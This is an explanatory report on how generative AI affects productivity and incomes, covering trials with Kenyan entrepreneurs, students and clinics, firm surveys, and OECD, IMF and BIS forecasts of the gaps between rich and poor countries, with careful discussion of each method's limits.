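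### Business advice in Kenya

Weaker workers gained most in the call centre, but a trial with small business owners in Kenya had the opposite result. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 entrepreneurs for five months and gave a randomly chosen group an assistant built on GPT-4 that answered business questions over WhatsApp.

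On average, the assistant had no clear effect on revenues and profits. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well before the trial gained just over 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly ended up about 8% worse off than similar entrepreneurs without the assistant.

Otis and colleagues found that the two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they followed and how they carried them out. The World Bank's explanation is a little different. It says that stronger entrepreneurs kept asking until they got advice that fitted their business, while weaker ones followed generic suggestions. In both explanations, the user's judgement mattered. Advice to cut prices, for example, may bring more customers to a shop with healthy margins, but it can ruin one that barely breaks even.

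A call centre agent needs less of this judgement, because the assistant was trained on thousands of successful chats about the same software. This may be why AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak workers in the call centre but widened it in Kenya.

The entrepreneurs who gained could keep the extra profit, but Kenya as a whole may have gained less than they did. If a tailor uses AI to write better advertisements and wins $100 of orders from the tailor next door, Kenyans buy no more clothes than before. Comparing the profits of the people in a trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from neighbouring businesses' lost sales.

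The World Bank reports a larger effect from a study of start-ups in middle- and high-income countries. Start-ups that learned how other firms had used AI successfully were 44% more likely to adopt it, and their revenues almost doubled. The same caution applies here, because these firms had already won places in a programme for promising start-ups and so probably resemble Kenya's stronger entrepreneurs more than its weaker ones.

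### Lessons, clinics and farms

In public services, the gains go mainly to pupils and patients, at least at first. The next table shows results reported by the World Bank. The school results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores vary. The average gain across six studies of AI tutoring in five countries was 0.12, which would move an average student past about 5 of every 100 classmates.

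| Place and participants | What they used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana, school pupils | AI maths tutor | +0.36 standard deviations |
| Nigeria, secondary students | Chatbot for English lessons | +0.31 on the study's own test, +0.21 on a school exam |
| Türkiye, secondary students | Ordinary chatbot for maths practice | −0.09 in an exam without the chatbot |
| Türkiye, secondary students | Chatbot designed to protect learning | −0.05 in the same exam |
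| Bangladesh, eye clinics | AI that checks images for diabetic eye disease | 39.5% more patients screened per day |
| Rwanda, eye patients | Immediate AI result instead of a delayed human one | 30.1% better follow-up of referrals |
| Kenya, health workers | Language model that checks their decisions | Better records and treatment choices, no significant improvement in clinical outcomes |

The Ghanaian trial covered about 1,000 pupils, but in only 11 schools. Pupils with the tutor used it for an hour a week on top of their normal maths lessons, and the comparison group got no extra hour. The Nigerian students also used their chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, in extra sessions after school. Some of the improvement in both studies may therefore have come from more teaching time rather than from AI. The Nigerian study's own test also included questions about AI and digital skills, so the school exam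 is the better guide to what the students learned.

Nearly a thousand students took part in the Turkish trial, which also used GPT-4. Both chatbots helped students solve practice problems, but many who had the ordinary one asked it for the answers. The other gave hints instead, which reduced the harm.

The health results suggest that AI helps most when it does the work of specialists who are in short supply. Low-income countries have fewer than 1,000 radiologists in total. AI seems less useful when it advises health workers who then have to judge the advice. Much like the weaker entrepreneurs in Kenya, health workers in a Nigerian study couldn't reliably tell a language model's good suggestions from its bad ones, though they found its feedback helpful.

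A government also has to pay for these tools. An assessment in the Indian state of Maharashtra found that software from Qure.ai, an Indian company, detected tuberculosis on X-rays more accurately than radiologists and at a lower cost. At temporary lung clinics in Nigeria, adding AI screening to symptom questions found only eight more cases and raised costs significantly. Software licences and portable X-ray machines were major expenses there, and much of that money probably left the country.

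The best farming trial evaluated a phone service in the Indian state of Odisha that gives farmers advice for as little as 15 cents each per year. In this randomised trial, rice farmers who received the advice had better harvests and fewer severe losses, and the benefits were 9 to 15 times the cost. But the service began in 2018 and added AI later, so the trial is good evidence that farmers benefit from timely advice and weaker evidence that generative AI improves it.

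In Ethiopia, wheat yields rose 38% after more than 50,000 farmers received fertiliser advice for their own plots instead of standard recommendations. Users of an AI adviser called Virtual Agronomist, which operates in seven African countries, had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of their neighbours. However, its users chose to sign up, and the World Bank warns that they may have been better farmers to begin with.

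Who benefits from a larger harvest depends on how many farmers have one. If one farmer grows 22 sacks of rice instead of 20 and sells them at $20 each, her income rises from $400 to $440. If every farmer grows 10% more and the price falls to $18, she earns $396, and the people who buy rice get the whole gain. Farmers who sell at a world price or a price fixed by the government would keep more of the gain.

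### What companies report

Companies in rich countries have noticed little effect from AI so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% reported that it had not changed their productivity (volume of sales per employee) over the previous three years. More than 90% reported no effect on employment.

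The average effect on productivity was 0.29% over the whole three years. It was similar in the United States, Britain and Germany, and higher in Australia, at 0.49%. British information and communications firms reported an effect of 0.8%.

These averages are rough because executives chose between no effect, an effect of less than 5% and an effect of more than 5%, in either direction. Yotzov and colleagues counted the smaller effects as 2.5% and the larger ones as 7.5%. An executive whose firm had become 0.5% more productive might easily have answered "no effect", which would make the average too low. If most of the small gains were closer to 1% than to 2.5%, the average would be too high.

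Other studies find larger productivity gains. The World Bank cites a survey of 750 American finance chiefs which implies that AI raised productivity in finance and highly skilled services by 0.8 percentage points in 2025. It also cites a study of 12,000 European firms in which adopting AI raised labour productivity by an average of 4% between 2019 and 2024.

The European figure applies only to firms that adopted AI, but this explains little of the difference. If the 69% of firms using AI in the four-country survey account for the whole 0.29%, they gained about 0.4% on average, a tenth of the European estimate. The European study covers earlier years, when businesses used AI more often to analyse data than to write text. Firms that adopt AI also tend to be better managed, and the effect of better management is hard to separate from the effect of AI.

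None of these figures shows how firms divided the gain. Suppose a German firm has sales of $200,000 per employee. A gain of 0.29% adds $580 per employee a year. If the firm buys each employee a $20 monthly subscription from an American AI company, $240 of that goes to the United States. The firm must also pay for any materials needed for the extra sales, and the rest can go to higher profits, higher wages or lower prices.

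In European regions that develop AI, each doubling of AI innovation may reduce workers' share of income by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, from an average of 52%, according to the World Bank. The effect could differ in regions that only use AI.

### From firms to whole economies

The highest national estimate so far of AI's effect on productivity is for the United States. The World Bank cites a 2026 study by Brynjolfsson which found that output per hour in American non-farm businesses was 2.2% higher in 2026 than forecasters had predicted in January 2020, and attributes the difference to AI.

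AI may account for only part of the 2.2% difference after six years. Forecasters in January 2020 didn't foresee the pandemic, the spread of remote work or the surge in new businesses, and ChatGPT did not exist for almost half of the period. The difference is large enough to matter, but it is more than seven times the three-year effect that executives reported.

Large gains on particular tasks can easily produce only small national gains. The World Bank reports task-level gains of about 6 to 88%, but the 88% is the share of developers who said they felt more productive in a survey by GitHub, which sells an AI coding tool. The next table uses invented figures to show what happens to a more modest gain of 20%.

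| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in office jobs | 50% | 10% |
| Office workers who use AI | 50% | 20% |
| Share of their time spent on tasks AI helps with | 20% | 20% |
| Time saved on those tasks | 20% | 20% |
| Time saved across all workers | 1% | 0.08% |

If the rich country took three years to reach 1%, the effect would be about 0.3% a year, which is hard to distinguish from the normal ups and downs of productivity. In the poor country, one bad harvest could reduce output by many times 0.08%.

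Light use also limits the gains from AI in real firms. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if they got twice as much done in that time, they would save 1.5 hours, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. In the World Bank's survey of six developing countries, about 10% of firms used AI agents or automated a whole process with AI, compared with 24% in the United States.

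Saving time also may not raise output by the same amount, so Fan and Nguyen's estimate that AI saves time worth 3.4% of GDP can be consistent with much smaller effects on productivity. Suppose a software team spends two days writing a feature and three days testing it. If AI halves the writing time, the feature takes four days instead of five, a saving of 20% rather than 50%. To save more, the team has to change how it tests. Similarly, the clinics in Bangladesh can screen many more patients, but this prevents blindness only if there are enough eye doctors to treat those who need it.

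Such changes take time, and they can make productivity look worse at first. When employees spend a month building a new AI system, statisticians count their hours as labour but may not count the unfinished system as output. Measured productivity rises later, when people use the system.

Statisticians also miss some gains altogether because they often value public education and health care by the cost of providing them. If a Nigerian school teaches more English with the same budget, GDP may not change until its students find better jobs, perhaps in another country.

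### Older models and missing evidence

All the trials described here used models that are less capable than newer ones. The call centre used GPT-3, which is from 2020, and the trials in Kenya, Nigeria and Türkiye used GPT-4, which is from 2023. Even the trials published in 2026 mostly tested earlier models, because running a trial and analysing the results takes a year or more. Few studies have yet measured how much the systems released in 2026 improve productivity.

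Better models won't necessarily produce the same pattern of gains. A newer model might identify a diagnosis that an older one missed, or prompt a struggling shopkeeper for her costs before suggesting lower prices, but a more fluent model may also make bad advice more convincing. In customer support, newer systems can handle many conversations without an agent. The remaining agents might then solve far more problems an hour with AI's help, while total wages in the Philippines could fall because fewer people would have jobs.

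Poor countries have no counterpart to the survey by Yotzov and colleagues. The World Bank asked firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand how they used AI and what they expected from it, but the answers don't show how AI affected productivity. The survey also left out unregistered firms and those with fewer than five workers, although almost 90% of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses with fewer than ten people. Several Chinese studies find that AI raised productivity, especially in large firms, but China has far more engineers and better digital infrastructure than most developing countries.

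Trials can't fill this gap yet. A review cited by the World Bank found almost 10,000 studies of AI in health care, but only 57 tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and staff in a poor setting. Just 17 of those measured the tool's effect on patients' health or on the quality, amount or cost of care. Trials of AI tutoring are also few and small, and researchers are more likely to publish successful ones, so the average gain of 0.12 standard deviations may be an overestimate.

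It is therefore impossible to say whether AI has raised national productivity in Kenya or Nigeria by a few tenths of a per cent or not at all. Philippine call centres' contracts with foreign clients would show whether the clients now pay less for each problem solved, and payroll records would show whether agents' pay has risen, but companies rarely publish either.

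## Forecasts of each country's income gain from AI

Nobody has measured how much AI adds to national income in most countries, so economists estimate it by combining results for individual tasks with data on each country's industries and firms. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues did this for the OECD and G20 countries in *AI Meets Trade* (2026). In their central scenario, AI adds 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person over ten years, depending on the country.

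After ten years, a country at the top of this range would be nearly 10% richer than it would have been without AI, and a country at the bottom would be 1% richer. If people in the first country initially earned four times as much as people in the second, they would end up earning about 4.35 times as much.

### From faster tasks to higher productivity

The estimate for each industry comes from multiplying three numbers:

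Productivity gain = gain on each task × share of tasks exposed to AI × rise in adoption

The gain on each task is 30%, an average of the most precise results from trials in which people used AI for work. A task is exposed if a language model from 2023 could make it at least 50% faster. Exposure ranges from 20% of tasks in India to 40% in Luxembourg. If one also counts software built on those models, the range is just over 30% to 60%.

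Only about 4% of firms in OECD countries had adopted AI in 2024, with adoption strictly defined as regular use in a firm's main business, such as making goods or serving customers. Filippucci and colleagues project adoption in 2034 from the history of older technologies. Ten years after these became easy to use, electricity had reached 23% of American firms, computers and the internet 40%, and mobile phones 60% of Americans. If AI follows these paths, adoption in leading countries such as the United States and Korea reaches about 30% in the slow scenario and 60% in the fast one, but only 2 to 10% in Mexico and Colombia.

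The next table applies the formula to three invented cases.

| | Exposure | Rise in adoption | Gain over ten years | Gain per year | With extra capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading country, cautious assumptions | 0.40 | 0.30 | 3.6% | 0.35% | 0.5% |
| Leading country, more capable AI | 0.55 | 0.40 | 6.6% | 0.64% | 1.0% |
| Lagging country | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.45% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

The first row gives 30% × 0.4 × 0.3 = 3.6% over ten years, or about 0.35% a year. More productive firms also tend to buy more machines and computers, so Filippucci and colleagues multiply the income gain by 1.5, which gives about 0.5% a year. They admit this multiplier is simplistic. The second row is closer to their central scenario for a leading country and roughly reproduces the top of their range.

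The lagging country's exposure is only a quarter lower than that in the first row, but its adoption rises only a sixth as much. Adoption also explains most of the differences between real countries. If every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, even those that benefit least would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, instead of about 0.1.

| Countries | Extra income growth per year, slow to fast scenario |
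|---|---|
| United States, Switzerland, Luxembourg | 0.4 to 1.2 points |
| China and India, assuming high adoption | 0.4 to 1.0 points |
| Indonesia, South Africa | 0.05 to 0.25 points |
| Mexico, Colombia | 0.03 to 0.2 points |

The adoption figures for many countries are estimates. Latin American countries had no comparable surveys, so Filippucci and colleagues predicted adoption from digital infrastructure, skills and capacity for innovation. Using this method, they estimated that 0.04% of firms in India use AI. But several informal surveys put adoption in India and China about 50% above the American level, so the researchers also tried 9.3%, and the gains in the table depend on that number. That figure is probably much too high for India, where most people work in informal businesses and the World Bank found that formal firms use AI less than American ones do.

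Some hopes for AI go far beyond these results. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Macroeconomic Consequences of AI* (2025) describes hopes in developing economies that total factor productivity could add two to four percentage points a year to growth. Under the formula, AI alone would add two points only if every firm adopted it and about 73% of all tasks were exposed to it. The IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, has said that AI could add nearly one point a year to Asia's growth if countries make good use of it, according to Business Today's *IMF Says AI Could Boost Asia Growth* (2026). In the OECD model, a country that adopts AI as widely as the leaders could gain that much, but this is several times the forecast for Indonesia.

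### How trade changes the gains

Filippucci and colleagues then put the productivity gains into a model of trade between 76 countries, each with 45 industries. Firms that need less labour and capital for each unit of output charge less, and customers switch to cheaper suppliers. Workers move between industries, but machines and buildings do not. Prices fall most in services such as finance and computing, and least in farming, fishing and construction.

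Samuelson's good and bad cases can happen at once in this model, because a country's imports become cheaper but its exporters may have to cut their prices to compete. Suppose a country has an income of $100 billion, exports $25 billion of goods and services and imports the same amount. If other countries adopt AI and it does not, its imports might become 4% cheaper, which saves $1 billion. If its exporters cut prices by 3% to keep their customers, that costs them $0.75 billion and leaves the country $0.25 billion better off.

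Filippucci and colleagues estimated how much each country would gain if it adopted no AI while all the others did. The median OECD country would gain only about 0.03 points a year, because lost competitiveness would cancel nearly all the benefit of cheaper imports. Britain, which exports a lot of financial services, and Israel, which exports computing services, would each lose about 0.2 points a year through weaker competitiveness, about a quarter of what they gain when they do adopt AI. Oil and mineral exporters such as Norway and Australia would also lose, since buyers can easily replace one country's oil or ore with another's.

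When every country adopts AI to some extent, cheaper foreign products account for up to half of the total gain in some Central and Eastern European countries, and for even more in some Latin American ones. This share is high partly because those countries gain little from their own AI. In absolute terms, foreign AI adds more in Ireland and Luxembourg (about 3 to 4% of income over the decade) than in countries such as Mexico, Greece and Latvia (1 to 1.5%). Mexico and Colombia also lose some of the benefit because their producers become less competitive.

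### Learning from suppliers

Firms may also learn from foreign suppliers how to use AI. A shop that buys from an AI-run warehouse, for example, might start using similar software to manage its own stock. In a separate set of scenarios, Filippucci and colleagues assume that adoption rises faster in industries that buy many inputs from countries where more firms use AI.

Suppose an industry spends 20% of the value of its output on inputs from a country where adoption is 6 percentage points higher. Its exposure to foreign know-how is then 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points. Its adoption rises over the decade by an extra 1.2 points if the learning effect is one for one, or by 7.2 points if learning is six times as strong.

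Nobody knows how strong this learning effect is for AI. When Filippucci and colleagues base its strength on patent data about how inventions spread between countries, it changes income gains little. In another scenario, they assume the effect is about six times stronger, and Mexico's income gain triples because it buys so much from the United States. The gains of Chile, Costa Rica and Colombia rise by 40 to 90%, and those of Greece and several Central and Eastern European countries by 30 to 40%. Other countries gain little extra.

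In the scenario with strong learning, the researchers chose the strength of learning so that adoption in the four Latin American OECD members would rise as much as in the EU members that benefit least from AI. The scenario therefore shows what would happen if Latin America caught up, but it isn't evidence that it will. Even then, the ranking of countries stays much the same.

### Forecasts from the IMF and the BIS

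Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, include low-income countries, which the OECD's published results leave out. Their formula for a country's productivity gain is, in effect:

Productivity gain = US gain × (exposure × preparedness, relative to the US) × access

Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. It is 0.77 for the United States, 0.64 for China and about 0.35 for low-income countries. A country with half the American exposure and half the American preparedness gets a quarter of the American productivity gain. Access is 1 if a country can freely obtain AI technology, and lower if it can't.

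The researchers assume that AI raises American productivity by either 1.5% or 4.3% over ten years. They chose a wide range because other economists disagree widely. Acemoglu expects AI to be profitable for 4.6% of tasks and to raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, while Aghion and Bunel expect it to be profitable for 30% of tasks and to raise productivity by 6.8%. The researchers put the results into a model in which countries also trade, save and invest.

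| GDP gain after ten years | Low productivity growth | High productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies outside Europe* | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| EU and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East and Africa* | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging Asia, Central Asia and Russia* | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |
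| Rest of the world | 0.7% | 2.2% |

*These groups also contain a few European countries.

Cerutti and colleagues say that AI could affect growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries. In the table, advanced economies gain at least twice as much as the rest of the world, a group made up mainly of low-income countries. Compared with the low-income group itself, the United States gains twice as much and the EU about 1.6 times as much. The differences are far larger in money. A 5.4% gain is worth $378 a month to someone who earns $7,000 a month, while a 2.7% gain is worth $2.70 a month to someone who earns $100.

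The model also predicts that rich countries' currencies will lose some value in real terms, because AI lowers the price there of services that people rarely buy from abroad, such as education and health care. The weaker currencies make rich countries' exports cheaper, which helps foreign customers but puts more pressure on foreign competitors.

If emerging economies other than China and low-income countries have only half as much access to AI, their GDP gains fall by about one percentage point on average. The United States then gains more than three times as much as the low-income group. Even if every country in these two groups were as prepared for AI as the best-prepared country in its group, large gaps between rich and poor countries would remain. Imam and Temple recommend making AI cheaper to learn and introduce in countries with weaker skills, instead of only widening access to it.

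The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, reaches a similar result. In *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies*, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2026) simulate the effects of AI raising American productivity by 0.5% a year for a decade. GDP rises by over two percentage points more in advanced economies than in emerging ones. If the gaps in preparedness between other countries and the United States halve, the difference falls below one point.

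The agreement between the IMF and BIS studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use the IMF's preparedness index and the same research on which jobs are exposed to AI. The BIS study counts Korea and Singapore as emerging economies, while the IMF study counts them as advanced. Moving these well-prepared countries to the advanced group would probably widen the gap between advanced and emerging economies in the BIS results.

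The BIS paper *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2025) estimates short-run effects from actual growth in 16 industries in 56 economies. It finds that between 2022 and 2023, industries more exposed to AI grew faster than others in countries that were better prepared. It estimates that a standard increase in preparedness raises growth by 0.6 percentage points in advanced economies and 0.45 in emerging ones, each measured against the country with the smallest effect.

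AI probably did not cause all of this. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, and most executives surveyed three years later reported no effect on productivity. Finance and information services may have grown faster in well-prepared countries for other reasons, such as different recoveries from the pandemic. The study also uses American scores for how exposed each industry is to AI, but a bank in India may divide its work differently from one in New York.

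### How long the gap could last

All these forecasts could exaggerate the permanent gap, because a ten-year forecast may end before poorer countries catch up. Filippucci and colleagues assume that adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, and that countries differ only in how far along this curve they are. The next table shows two hypothetical countries on the same curve. The leader starts with 5% of firms using AI, and the follower, about nine years behind, starts with 0.5%.

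| Years from now | Leading country | Follower | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 40% | 6% | 34 |
| 20 | 89% | 45% | 45 |
| 30 | 99% | 91% | 8 |

The gap grows for about two decades and then almost disappears. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) likewise concludes that AI could cause a temporary but possibly long-lasting divergence between Asian countries. In its model, well-prepared advanced economies adopt AI early and immediately grow faster. Emerging and developing economies adopt it later, and their growth slows at first because capital becomes more expensive.

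For example, if the AI boom raises interest rates from 6% to 7%, a Vietnamese company that borrows $10 million for a factory pays an extra $100,000 a year in interest. It may cancel the factory, even though neither the company nor its customers use AI yet. In the model, reforms that improve productivity and skills lead to earlier AI adoption and a larger eventual gain.

Che and colleagues also expect AI to widen gaps within countries. Highly skilled workers benefit most, and older people who own shares and other assets gain relative to younger people who live mainly on their wages. Governments can redistribute some of the gains, but the economic costs of doing so depend on each country's finances and age structure.

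The spread of earlier technologies gives some reason to doubt that the gap will close. Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries get new technologies sooner than they used to but still use them much less intensively than rich ones. If AI follows that pattern, adoption in the follower might level off at 50% instead of approaching 100%, and the gap, which looks temporary in the models, would be permanent.

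### What the forecasts leave out

The OECD forecast doesn't include income from producing AI. Most of that income goes to the United States, China and the countries that make AI hardware, so the forecast understates how far they will pull ahead of countries that only use AI. For the United States, the missing amount is still fairly small. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to about a third of a per cent of American GDP when annualised, and some of that came from American customers. The omission matters much more for Taiwan, where forecast growth of over 10% in 2026 is due in large part to AI hardware.

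The IMF model leaves out foreign ownership, so its GDP gains overstate what residents receive in countries where foreigners own many of the firms that use AI.

Filippucci and colleagues also assume that competition makes firms pass on their savings. If an American software company saves $10 million and keeps it as profit, its customers in Mexico gain nothing. Keeping savings as profit would widen the gap, since cheaper imports make up so much of Mexico's gain. Mexican competitors would face less pressure to cut prices, but in the central scenario they lose much less from that pressure than Mexican buyers gain from cheaper imports. Nordhaus's estimates suggest that competition eventually makes firms pass most savings on to buyers, though perhaps not within ten years.

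The trade data are from 2019, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. International trade in services has grown since then, so lagging countries may benefit more from other countries' AI than the model estimates. New tariffs and other trade barriers have the opposite effect.

The OECD model also assumes that the share of people in work stays constant and that companies don't bring offshored work home. Both assumptions make the forecast too favourable to countries such as India that sell office services abroad. But the forecast doesn't account for how better translation could make it easier for people in poorer countries to sell their work. Filippucci and colleagues say there isn't enough evidence yet to estimate that effect.

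### More capable AI and a more divided world

AI has improved greatly since 2023, so the exposure scores are almost certainly too low. If the share of exposed tasks were 20 percentage points higher everywhere, the leading country's ten-year gain in the cautious example would rise from 3.6% to 5.4%, and the lagging country's gain would rise from 0.45% to 0.75%. The lagging country's gain would grow more in proportion, but the gap between the two countries would widen from about 3.2 to 4.7 percentage points because so few firms in the lagging country use AI.

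More capable AI could also be easier to adopt. If adoption in the lagging country then rose by 15 percentage points instead of 5, its gain would be 2.25% and the gap would return to about 3.2 points. An AI system that a small firm can use without hiring specialists would therefore narrow the gap more than one that only performs more tasks in firms that already use AI.

Robots could change the pattern further, because the current exposure scores give little weight to physical work. Cerutti and colleagues note that China's score may understate its factories' gains if AI improves their machines. But they also cite research by Alonso and colleagues finding that robots could reduce GDP in developing countries by replacing unskilled workers.

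The OECD formula counts only the gains from doing existing work faster, so it also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries. A malaria drug discovered with AI could benefit poor countries most, even if an American company owned it.

Political barriers between countries would probably hurt lagging economies more than leading ones. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) models political tensions that make it more expensive to invest across borders. In the model, the loss from moderate tensions is equivalent to 0.42 to 1.02% of lifetime consumption, and the loss from extreme tensions is about five times as large. Countries that lag in AI generally lose 4 to 9 times as much as the leaders, because they need foreign money and equipment to catch up.

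That ratio depends on the model's assumptions about the two groups. Toledo and Montes-Rojas assume that firms in lagging countries can borrow less against their assets and that AI equipment plays a smaller part in production there. When they remove these differences, both groups lose equally.

Countries on good terms with both rival blocs may even benefit from moderate tensions, because investment that can't flow directly between the blocs can pass through these countries. In the model, a country in Mexico's position gains the equivalent of 0.35 to 0.72% of lifetime consumption this way. If the blocs separate almost completely, it loses this advantage because its own links with them become more expensive too.
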